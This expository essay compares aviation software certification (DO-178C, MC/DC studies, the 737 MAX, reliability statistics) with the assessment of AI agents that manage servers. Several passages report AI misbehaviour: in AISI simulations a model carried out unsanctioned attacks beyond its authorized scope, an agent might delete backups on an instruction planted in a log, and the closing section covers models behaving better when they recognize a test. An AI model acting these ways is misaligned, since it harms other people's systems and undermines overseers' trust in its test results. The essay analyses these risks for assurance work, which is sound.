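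After a model update, engineers cannot retest only the affected parts, as they would with an ordinary tool. They also cannot assume that a newer version will stay within its limits better. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorized scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings may be right, since the tests differed and a more capable model completes more of the attacks it attempts.

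GPT-6.1 Astra then did worse on scope in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI shelved it and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested.

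The server company could keep one version of the model by downloading its weights and running its own copy. It would also have to freeze the agent's memory, because an agent that learns from feedback can change its behaviour without a new version. Alternatively, the company could repeat every test after each update. Running 2,000 simulated faults, at half an hour each, would take 20 hours if 50 ran at once, which is far easier than repeating flight tests. Passing would show that the agent could still handle those faults, but its behaviour in other situations might have changed. The World Economic Forum essay raises the question of whether permission remains valid when software behaviour changes. The cautious approach for the server agent is to suspend permission after each update until the company has repeated the tests.

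### The comparison with a human administrator

Companies give human administrators the same passwords as AI agents without listing everything they know how to do, so some people want to judge AI by average human performance. Khlaaf and Myers West reject this standard because AI systems fail in ways that differ unpredictably from human failures. A manager can assume that a human administrator who understands firewalls will not delete the backups because of an instruction in a log entry, but an agent that did equally well in the interview might do so.

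An agent's average error rate also would not show whether its copies will fail at the same time. If the company runs a copy on each of its 200 servers, every copy may make the same mistake in the same minute, much as two flight computers running the same program would fail together.

### Approving one narrow use

There is a strong reply to the sceptics in DO-330. Approval covers only a tool's use on one project, so nobody has to show that an agent is safe at everything. Khlaaf agrees with much of this. She considers it unproductive to assume that anyone must first evaluate a general model for every conceivable task, and she proposes a risk assessment for each intended use. Assessors would examine the application, the people involved, the ways harm could arise, the groups the system could treat unfairly and the assets at stake, then rate each hazard by its severity and likelihood. She concedes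 that determining the probability of an AI failure is still an open problem.

The server company could follow this advice by reducing the agent's job to installing updates from an approved list. A conventional program would take one server out of use, copy its disk and give the agent a password that works only on that machine. The agent could run only four commands. If the server failed its checks after the update, the program would restore the disk from the copy.

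| What aviation assumes | Agent that looks after all the servers | Agent that installs approved updates |
|---|---|---|
| An intended function | Open-ended | Install the listed updates |
| Bounded conditions | Any fault and any text | One isolated server with known software |
| Requirements that explain all behaviour | No | No, but it has only four commands |
| A fixed version | Depends on the vendor | Yes, if the company runs its own copy of the model |
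| The same faults in tests and in service | Uncertain | Uncertain, but the program can restore the disk |

The smaller job gives engineers a function, a domain and a version of the agent to assess. It doesn't make the model's behaviour explainable or guarantee that the agent will act in service as it did in tests. The company relies on the password, the short list of commands and the disk copy to limit the harm from those two gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend simple checks of this kind, and software has to enforce them. If the company only told the agent to stay on one server, it would be relying on the kind of boundary that GPT-6 Astra crossed in AISI's simulations.

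The reply is most convincing for an agent that only looks for problems. Suppose the agent can read the servers' settings but not change them, and reports any that look unsafe, while the company keeps all its other security checks. By aviation's criteria it would need only TQL-5, a level at which a team can qualify a tool without knowing how it works inside. So aviation does not always demand requirements that explain everything a piece of software does. The company would still have to deal with DO-330's provision on determinism and prevent the agent from sending outsiders what it reads.

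This reply is weaker for agents with broader jobs. The company wanted an agent to handle unexpected faults, but an agent that only installs updates would have to wake an engineer when one occurred, and an ordinary script could do much of its remaining work. The vendor of a product like dots does not know what each customer will use it for. Customers would therefore have to assess their own uses, as buyers of a commercial tool do under DO-330, but few people who pay $20 a month for an assistant will write operational requirements for it.

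## Does following the standards make software safe?

Airliners have an excellent safety record, and nearly all of their software follows DO-178C or one of its predecessors. It is hard to show that the standard helped produce the record, though people who want to borrow aviation's methods for AI tend to assume it did.

### The service record

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) reported that investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. It added that software had recently made flying much safer. Half of all aviation deaths used to occur in crashes where pilots lost track of their position and flew sound aircraft into the ground. Warning systems that depend on software have largely eliminated these crashes.

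Software can fail in flight without causing a crash, so a record without crashes does not show that the software never failed. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes several flights in which other safeguards prevented a disaster. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in one engine, and a second began to fluctuate. A computer that managed the fuel had failed, and faulty logic kept it in control although a working backup was available. The pilot landed safely in Amsterdam. That August, the pilot of a Boeing 777 leaving Perth received warnings that the aircraft was flying too fast and also that it was about to stall. Its software had recorded the failure of a sensor but did not check the sensor's status again after a restart. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, but the aircraft still climbed 2,000 feet. He eventually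 brought it back to Perth.

Rushby guesses from incidents like these that recent airborne software may fail dangerously about once every ten million flight hours, or more often. Once every ten million hours would be a hundred times the rate regulators accept for a catastrophic failure.

The record also has several other possible causes. Authorities investigate every accident and serious incident, and later designs incorporate the lessons. Airliners resemble each other, and a new generation arrives only every 10 or 20 years. A small number of experienced companies write most of the software, and Boeing and Airbus supervise them closely. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft extensively, although DO-178B gives software developers no credit for this testing. Because of these other possible causes, Rushby is unsure why the standard worked.

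A fair test would compare similar aircraft whose software did and did not follow the standard, but there are none whose software did not. Rushby saw that companies were sending more software work to contractors with no tradition of safety engineering, which might help to separate the effect of the standard from that of experience and culture. If experience and culture explain much of the record, these contractors should produce worse software even when they meet the same objectives. But companies don't publish their data on errors, so outsiders usually learn of an error only after it has caused an incident.

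In at least one other field, computer security, certification has not worked as intended. The National Research Council compares two versions of Microsoft Windows. Windows 2000 went through a security evaluation that took about three years and cost many millions of dollars. For Windows Server 2003, Microsoft instead analysed likely attacks and ran automatic checks on the code during development. Even before it was evaluated, Windows Server 2003 had critical vulnerabilities at about half the rate of Windows 2000. The evaluators had concentrated on documents about security features such as access control, while attackers could exploit a coding error anywhere in the system. DO-178C requires a much closer examination of code, but the case shows that an expensive and demanding approval process can miss serious errors.

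### The C-130J review

In the best-known attempt to measure the effect of software levels, two British companies used static analysis in the mid-1990s to examine level A and level B software for the Lockheed C-130J Hercules, a military transport aircraft. In 2003, Andy German of the defence company QinetiQ summarized results from this and other work in CrossTalk, an American journal of defence software.

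German reported no significant difference between the two levels in the rate of anomalies, meaning anything the analysts thought was wrong. The programming language seemed to matter far more. The worst program, written in C, had 500 anomalies per thousand lines, while code in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for verification, had four. About 1% of anomalies had safety implications.

Only level A requires MC/DC. The National Research Council reasoned that if level A software has just as many defects as software at a lower level, MC/DC does not significantly improve the chance of finding the serious ones.

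Dewi Daniels, who led one of the teams that analysed the C-130J, disputes this. *Thorough Test Suite?* (Daniels, 2019), his post to a mailing list for safety engineers, says that most of the software had not yet been through DO-178B verification, and that the analysts had to start before the code was tested because of schedule pressure. It adds that their counts included everything from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents. Martyn Thomas, an editor of the National Research Council's report, wrote in the same exchange that the article had "certainly misled" him if its data were as poor as Daniels said.

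Daniels was writing from memory more than twenty years later, and he allows that some of the programs may have completed verification. But he was there, and his account removes most of the comparison's value. MC/DC can't reduce defects in a program that nobody has tested yet, so one would expect similar rates at levels A and B at that stage whether or not MC/DC works.

The worst program he describes had a design that did not match its requirements and code that did not match the design. The supplier had never developed safety-critical software and had given the job to a single contractor. A designated engineering representative, an engineer whom the FAA authorizes to review work on its behalf, rejected the program, and another vendor supplied a replacement. This is only one anecdote, but in this case the review process kept very bad software out of an aircraft.

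### Experiments on MC/DC

Many engineers doubt that MC/DC is worth the money. In a survey that the National Research Council cites, 59% of respondents said that it rarely revealed errors and 12% that it never did. Three quarters called the cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. These are opinions, and few companies will publish the test results that could confirm or refute them.

Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite*, therefore used a program they could examine freely, about 6,000 lines of C that kept a scientific satellite pointing in the right direction. They first tested it against its specification, then measured coverage and wrote more tests to fill the gaps.

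The extra work found important errors. In an early version of the program, the number 1 meant that the satellite's solar paddles were open. The developers later gave each of the four paddles its own digit in a binary number, so that "all open" became 15, but parts of the program still checked for 1. With the paddles open, the program used the wrong figures for the satellite's mass distribution. The effect was too small for the first tests to reveal. Another error would have crashed the program if it selected an invalid magnetic sensor.

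Measuring coverage and writing the extra tests took about 40% of all testing time. MC/DC accounted for little of this, because 89% of the program's decisions contained a single condition. For those, MC/DC requires no more than the decision coverage already required at level B.

For the same reason, the study is better evidence for measuring coverage than for the step from level B to level A. Decision coverage could also have exposed the error with the paddles. Dupuy and Leveson reply that this was luck, because the faulty expression contained an "or", and decision coverage could have missed the same mistake next to an "and". They found one problem that only MC/DC could reveal, but it would have done no damage. They also had no comparison group, so another 40% of testing time spent some other way might have found as much.

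In a later experiment, reported in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues compared two sets of tests with the same total length. A tool generated one set by searching for inputs that would satisfy MC/DC, and the other set consisted of random inputs. They ran the tests on four avionics systems from Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of a medical infusion pump, planting up to 250 faults in each system, one at a time. The table shows the median share of faults that each set found when testers could see only the system's outputs.

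| System | Tests generated for MC/DC | Random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit display manager, first part | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Cockpit display manager, second part | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% |
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump, prescriptions | 31.6% | 11.3% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% |

Tests designed to satisfy the measure that aviation requires did worse than random tests on all four avionics systems. The tool that generated them looked for the shortest way to make each condition change a decision, so many of its tests ended before a wrong value inside the program could reach an output. Random tests usually ran longer. The random tests did badly on the other three systems because random inputs seldom reached much of the program.

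The infusion pump also came with a record of its developers' real mistakes. Many were omissions, such as a forgotten feature, and coverage can't reveal missing code. In the part that handles prescriptions, the recorded mistakes caused only 1.8% of the tests generated for MC/DC to fail, compared with 27.3% of the random tests.

MC/DC worked better for choosing among existing tests. Gay and colleagues generated random tests and kept a subset that preserved the coverage. On the avionics systems, these subsets found up to 7% more of the planted faults than random sets of equal length. This fits DO-178C, under which testers first write tests from the requirements and then use coverage to find what they missed. A team that has a tool generate tests directly for full coverage can end up with tests that are poor at finding faults.

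### Errors in code, requirements and assumptions

DO-178C takes the requirements as given, so it should catch mistakes in code better than mistakes in requirements. Published investigations mostly fit this pattern. Rushby wrote in 2011 that essentially all known failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, twice pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots. People and objects hit the ceiling, and at least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that one of the three units that supply flight data had sent brief false readings of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight control computers were supposed to ignore a false reading by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds.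 A second false reading arrived just as that time ran out, and the computers accepted it. They reacted as if the aircraft were close to stalling and pushed the nose down.

The code did what its designers intended, but the requirement for handling bad data was faulty because it rested on an incomplete idea of how the sensors could fail. The investigators knew of no similar event in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, so no ordinary amount of flight testing would have revealed it.

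In 2015 the FAA warned that a Boeing 787 left switched on for 248 days could lose all its main electrical power, even in flight. Each generator had a control unit with a software counter that would overflow after that time and shut the generator down. The figure matches a counter that adds one every hundredth of a second and overflows at 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion. An aircraft has four of these units for safety, but all four would have failed at once if they had been started at the same time. Boeing found the problem in a laboratory, and the FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off at regular intervals.

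This one was a coding error, an exception to what Rushby had observed four years earlier. It also got through only on the assumption that no airliner would stay switched on for eight months.

Ordering people to restart a system is a weak remedy. The National Research Council describes a similar timer at an air traffic control centre in California. The FAA knew about the timer and had ordered a restart every 30 days, but in September 2004 nobody restarted the system. The controllers lost radio contact with every aircraft, the backup system failed within a minute, and aircraft came too close to each other at least five times.

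**The A320 recall.** On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Mexico to New Jersey suddenly pitched down, and several passengers needed hospital treatment. Four weeks later, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the flight control computers. About 6,000 aircraft needed a correction before they could carry passengers again. Most went back to an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours. Radiation had always been able to flip a digit in a computer's memory, but the newer version did not protect well enough against the consequences. According to Airbus's explanation, the update had introduced a faulty assumption about what the software could rely on.

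In each case, redundancy, pilots or luck prevented a crash. The authorities then had every affected aircraft corrected, often within weeks. DO-178C doesn't provide that part of aviation's safety, so AI developers could not get it by copying the standard.

### The 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, the first off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and the second in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. In both crashes, a single angle-of-attack sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

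MCAS did what Boeing had specified. The mistakes were in the safety assessment, which comes before the work that DO-178C governs, so applying DO-178C more strictly would not have helped.

Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. That rating allowed a design that relied on one sensor. A catastrophic rating would have ruled it out, because the FAA doesn't allow a single failure to have a catastrophic effect.

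Boeing first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. That version acted only on evidence from two kinds of sensor, and it could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the requirement for a second kind of sensor and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but kept the "major" rating.

The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognize the problem within seconds, pull back on the control column, use a switch on the column to correct the stabilizer and, if necessary, cut off the stabilizer's motor. When Boeing tested this in a simulator, it moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but left out the other effects of a broken sensor. In the real emergencies, the control column shook to warn of a stall while the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. MCAS also started again five seconds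 after each correction.

Boeing had reason to doubt its assumption. A committee of the US House of Representatives found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the first crew did not know it existed.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more over its lifetime if nobody corrected the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction, and the second crash came less than five months later. Learning from accidents is one of the most likely reasons for aviation's good safety record, but in this case it was too slow to prevent the second crash.

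The FAA has never had enough staff to check everything itself, so it authorizes manufacturers' employees to make many findings on its behalf. Rushby concedes that this looks like a fox guarding a henhouse, but he also gives the argument that employees know their own systems better than an outside inspector could, and that there are more of them.

By the time of the MAX, the FAA had authorized a whole unit within Boeing, whose members reported to Boeing managers. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA delegated more work to this unit as the project went on, from 28 of 87 certification plans at first to 79 of 91 by November 2016.

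The arrangement failed mainly because information did not reach the FAA. Key officials did not learn how powerful MCAS had become. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need. Some employees who acted for the FAA knew about the ten-second response and did not report it. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of those who replied said they felt undue pressure.

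**The law.** Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it:

- The FAA approves the individual members of a manufacturer's unit and assigns its own advisers to work with them.
- A manager who puts undue pressure on a member, or interferes with the member's work for the FAA, exposes the company to civil penalties.
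- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot.
- For new and unusual features of critical systems, the FAA must review the assumptions about how people will respond before it delegates the remaining findings.

Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the nose rises too high. The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020.

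### Who reviews AI developers

The 737 MAX shows that a reviewer can work inside a company, with legal authority and access to its records, and still fail to stop a dangerous design. The checks on AI developers that lawmakers and companies introduced in 2026 give reviewers less power than the MAX's reviewers had.

Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the law's heaviest duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, an independent auditor must check each of these companies every year. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) explains that New York requires only one audit, when a developer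 becomes large enough for the state's law to apply.

Under the Illinois law, the developer hires the auditor, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. To limit the obvious danger in this arrangement, the law requires auditors to have expertise and forbids financial conflicts of interest, as EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* reports. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the full report, while the public sees a redacted summary. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small amounts for the companies the law covers.

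The auditor checks whether the AI developer has followed its own published safety framework, and could therefore approve a company that follows a weak one. A DO-178C reviewer could likewise approve a faithful implementation of MCAS, although an aircraft maker does not write the standard it has to meet.

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, objects that auditors will have to make "highly subjective determinations" without any national standard. Aviation's experience partly supports this objection. The National Research Council reports that different evaluators reached very different results under DO-178B, and that 76% of respondents in the industry survey noticed inconsistency between authorities. The authorities responded with more guidance and special training, and their decisions became more consistent. This supports writing standards for AI audits, but it doesn't justify delaying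 audits until those standards exist.

California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require people who carry out certain AI audits to enrol with the state first, and would let others report auditors' misconduct. This resembles the FAA's approval of individual representatives, but enrolment is a much weaker check than the FAA's selection.

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce the accord, so a company that ignores its auditor's conclusions risks only embarrassment.

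Anthropic and OpenAI also promised that month to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's first four assessors specialize in studying AI models and may know more about the subject than an accounting firm would, but OpenAI chose them and can limit what they see.

| Reviewer | Who selects the reviewer | Access | Consequence of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of an aircraft maker's authorized unit | The manufacturer employs the member, and the FAA approves the appointment | The project's records and staff | The FAA can refuse to approve the aircraft |
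| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | The developer hires the auditor, subject to rules on expertise and conflicts of interest | Evidence about whether the developer follows its framework, with protection for trade secrets | The state receives the full report and can seek penalties for violations |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Training data, test results and monitoring records, except what OpenAI withholds | Apollo can publish its findings |

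For decades, aviation manufacturers have paid the people who check their work, although this is the part of these arrangements that attracts the most suspicion. One such engineer rejected the worst program on the C-130J, and he could do so because the FAA backed him. An auditor in Illinois will be able to report to the attorney general, but neither of them can hold back a model if no law has been broken.

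The timing of the review also matters. Boeing made MCAS more dangerous late in the project, after the FAA had formed its view of the original version. AI developers change their products much faster, as OpenAI did with its Astra models in 2026. A yearly audit would reach most versions only after months of public use, unless developers had to report important changes as they made them, as aircraft makers now must.

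## How much reliability can testing and experience show?

Some software must not fail catastrophically more than once in a billion hours, and running it long enough to confirm that would take too long. Engineers can measure failure rates this way for pumps and other parts that wear out. If an authority could do the same for software, it would matter less who reviews it.

### What a clean test record supports

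Suppose a program fails at random, at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is *e*^(−*λt*). A program with a high failure rate would probably not survive a long test, so surviving one is evidence of a low rate. To be 95% confident, testers find the rate at which a program would have had only a 5% chance of passing. For any confidence *C*, the result is

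*λ* ≤ −ln(1 − *C*) / *t*

At 95% confidence, the fraction's numerator is about 3, so 1,000 hours without a failure shows only that the program fails no more than about three times per 1,000 hours. Showing a rate of one failure per billion hours would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years of testing on one computer, or a century of flying by 10,000 aircraft at 3,000 hours a year each. Even 28 million hours in service without a failure, which is the record of the A330 and A340 apart from Qantas flight 72, would support a rate of only about one failure per 9 million hours.

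The formula assumes that test conditions match those in service. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that an operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another.

The software must also stay the same. Correcting one fault may introduce a worse one, so testers who want to rely on the failure-free record alone have to restart it after each correction.

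Finally, someone has to notice every failure, which is difficult. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that can make a driverless car brake. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been a false alarm. To tell which, an analyst has to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done, and the reconstruction may be wrong.

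### Why debugging doesn't shorten the wait

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines the ways around this problem. One is a reliability growth model. Testers run a program until it fails, correct the fault, and repeat. They then plot how the failure rate falls and extend the line to predict the rate after the latest correction.

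Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. The first fault in one program caused a failure on 98% of inputs, and the sixth on fewer than one in a thousand. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults before the model predicted a failure rate low enough for a flight control system, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Each fault is harder to find than the last because those that cause frequent failures show up first.

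Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in a military-style command and control system, where the estimated time between failures less than quadrupled while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Testing faster than real time can help when a system receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input a day, and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing could reach aviation's level of evidence in about 16 months. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers have no idle time to skip. For any system, testers also have to check whether each answer is right, which can take much longer than producing it.

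### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone should believe about a program's future after seeing it run without failure. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a belief, called a prior, and updates it with evidence. They first imagined an observer who knows nothing about the program and treats every failure rate as equally plausible beforehand. After *t* clean hours, this observer's belief in a rate *λ* is proportional to *e*^(−*λt*). Averaging the program's chance of surviving another *s* hours over all those rates gives

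chance of surviving another *s* hours = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

When *s* equals *t*, the chance is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. An observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure before expecting an even chance of another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that it is unrealistic to assume complete ignorance, since engineers usually know something about how a program was built. So they worked out what an engineer would have to believe before a 1,000-hour test to conclude afterward that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours. In one of their examples, the engineer must already put that chance at 46%. The test raises it by only four percentage points, so nearly all the final confidence comes from the engineer's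 initial belief.

A good record with the same development method could justify only some of that belief. Suppose a company has used its method on ten projects and all ten programs were reliable enough. If we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the next program will be too is 11 in 12. That is far too low for a flight control system, even if we generously assume that the new project resembles the old ones.

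Mechanical engineers can allow for what they don't know by making a part stronger than it needs to be. Software has no equivalent safety margin, because it usually fails on a particular combination of events rather than under too much load. Mathematical proof helps, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave out something that matters.

The committee behind DO-178 reached a similar conclusion. It set no numerical limit on software errors because "currently available methods do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" at the level required, an explanation Littlewood and Strigini quote. They found this unsatisfactory, arguing that if a risk analysis needs a figure of one in a billion for the whole system, it is unreasonable to exempt the software. But they could not supply the missing figure, and neither could Butler and Finelli,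 who saw a choice between accepting a less demanding requirement and giving up on measuring reliability by experiment.

### Programs that fail together

Redundancy could reduce the testing needed if separately written programs fail independently. If three such programs each fail on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority, it fails only when at least two are wrong, which should happen on about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could then measure each program separately and calculate the system's failure rate from the results, instead of testing the whole system for centuries.

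Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same requirements. Each program had to pass 200 test inputs before the researchers accepted it, and then ran on a million more. The programs failed on only about seven inputs in 10,000 on average. But several programs failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict, and the researchers rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level.

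People working separately can make the same mistake. Even if they don't, their programs can fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random tenth of those and on no others. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail together on one in a million, but here they do so on one in 10,000. That is still a tenth as often as either program fails alone, which fits the evidence. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, say that separately written versions clearly bring some improvement, but engineers can't calculate how much by multiplying the programs' failure rates.

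They also can't settle the question by testing for shared failures. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. Testers who ran them for a century would most likely see no shared failure. They might then assume that the versions fail independently and conclude that the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

Knight and Leveson's students were not professional engineers, and programs good enough for an airliner might share fewer faults. No experiment of practical length could show whether they do, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave. The question is topical again because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports. If the same model writes them all, there is even less reason to expect independent mistakes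 than there was with 27 students.

### Combining test results with evidence of good development

Littlewood and Strigini's analysis allows for strong prior evidence if someone can justify it. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and no engineer can defend that much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as that the engineers are 90% confident that the system meets its design goal. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the least confidence in the claim after the test.

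*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A company that relies on testing alone needs 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe.

Now suppose the company can justify 90% confidence, before any road testing, that its cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. In the worst case consistent with this, there is a 90% chance that the cars are only just a hundred times safer and a 10% chance that they are very slightly worse than human drivers. The worse cars would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while the better ones would almost certainly do so. Driving that far without a death therefore reduces the 10% doubt to about 5%, which gives the company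 the 95% confidence it needs.

If the company can justify only 10% confidence in its goal, it needs 476 million miles, more than the ordinary formula requires. The benefit comes entirely from the quality of the earlier evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means. A well-verified run-time guard, like those used in aviation, can therefore also reduce the testing that the whole system needs.

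The method can't correct a poor prior. If the company's initial 90% confidence was unfounded, the conclusion is too. If that belief about the goal is the only prior, no amount of driving without failures can support a claim that the cars are better than the goal. Failures also greatly increase the mileage needed. Zhao and colleagues estimate that after 43 deaths, a company would need about 79 billion miles to show that its cars were 20% safer than people, compared with 5 billion by the classical method.

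Software updates also make reliability harder to show. Suppose the company releases new software after its 69 million clean miles. If it is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles to make the same claim. If it is only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, because its strong prior evidence was about the old version. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a similar limit when a vehicle moves to new conditions. In its example, 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raise confidence from about 84% to 90%, and more of them would add very little.

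Missing details in the records can also mislead a careful assessor. If a log shows that the monitor in a driverless car failed four times, but not whether it braked needlessly or missed a hazard, the assessor might make cautious assumptions to compensate. Salako and Muhammad show that the conclusion can still be dangerously optimistic, because an assumption that is cautious for one question may not be cautious for another.

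### A possible explanation for aviation's approvals

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggests that similar reasoning might explain how aviation can approve software without measuring its failure rate. Suppose the work done under DO-178C makes an authority 99% confident that a program contains no fault that could cause a catastrophe. A program without such faults never fails catastrophically, so the chance that it causes no catastrophe during the aircraft type's whole life is at least 99%, whether that means a thousand flights or a billion.

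Experience has to cover the other 1%. There might be only about 1,000 test flights before approval, which is little evidence about the hundreds of millions of flights that a successful airliner type may make. But at first the authority needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they support confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

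Rushby and colleagues offer this account as a hypothesis. They proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 programs that met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of a fault of the relevant kind. Without answers to questions like that, the 99% is only an illustration. The account is also of little use for a neural network that misses one image in 20, because we already know the network has faults, though it could still apply to a small program that guards the network.

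### Thirty thousand tasks for an agent

An AI agent works on separate tasks, so testers count tasks instead of hours. If the agent fails with probability *p* on each task, its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows how many tasks in a row the agent must complete without a failure to support different claims about *p* at 95% confidence.

| Claim about the agent | Tasks without a failure |
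|---|---|
| Succeeds at least 50% of the time | 5 |
| Succeeds at least 80% of the time | 14 |
| Fails at most once in 100 tasks | 299 |
| Fails at most once in 1,000 tasks | 2,995 |
| Fails at most once in 10,000 tasks | 29,956 |

The first two rows use success rates of 50% and 80%. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, compares agents by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the agents complete at these rates. This measure is useful for following progress, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone can leave an agent unsupervised. An agent with an 80% success rate has about an 11% chance of completing ten such tasks in a row. It fails 2,000 times as often as an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks.

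METR's figures don't show that agents are dangerous, either, because an agent can fail a task without causing harm, for example by giving up on a hard programming problem. A company that wants to know how often its agent deletes the wrong files has to count those deletions separately.

The server agent whose only job is to install approved updates could complete 30,000 trial installations in less than two weeks, if each took half an hour and 50 ran at once. One failure would raise the total required to about 47,000, if the company kept testing the same version.

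But the tasks have to be representative. Running 300 test cases a hundred times each would show how the agent handles those 300 cases, but little about how it would handle other cases. If the work can't be checked automatically, someone also has to judge the results. At ten minutes each, 30,000 results would take one person 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of work.

Strong prior evidence could reduce the 30,000. If the company could justify 90% confidence that a dangerous failure occurs at most once in a million tasks, conservative Bayesian inference would lower the number to about 7,500. A verified guard that blocks nearly all the dangerous actions would be a good reason for such confidence, but a vendor's assurance that the model is well trained would not be enough.

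### When the agent recognizes the test

All these figures are valid only if the agent behaves in tests as it would in service. Some models can recognize when they are being tested ("evaluation awareness"). If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, even a perfect score may be no evidence of how well it will work for customers.

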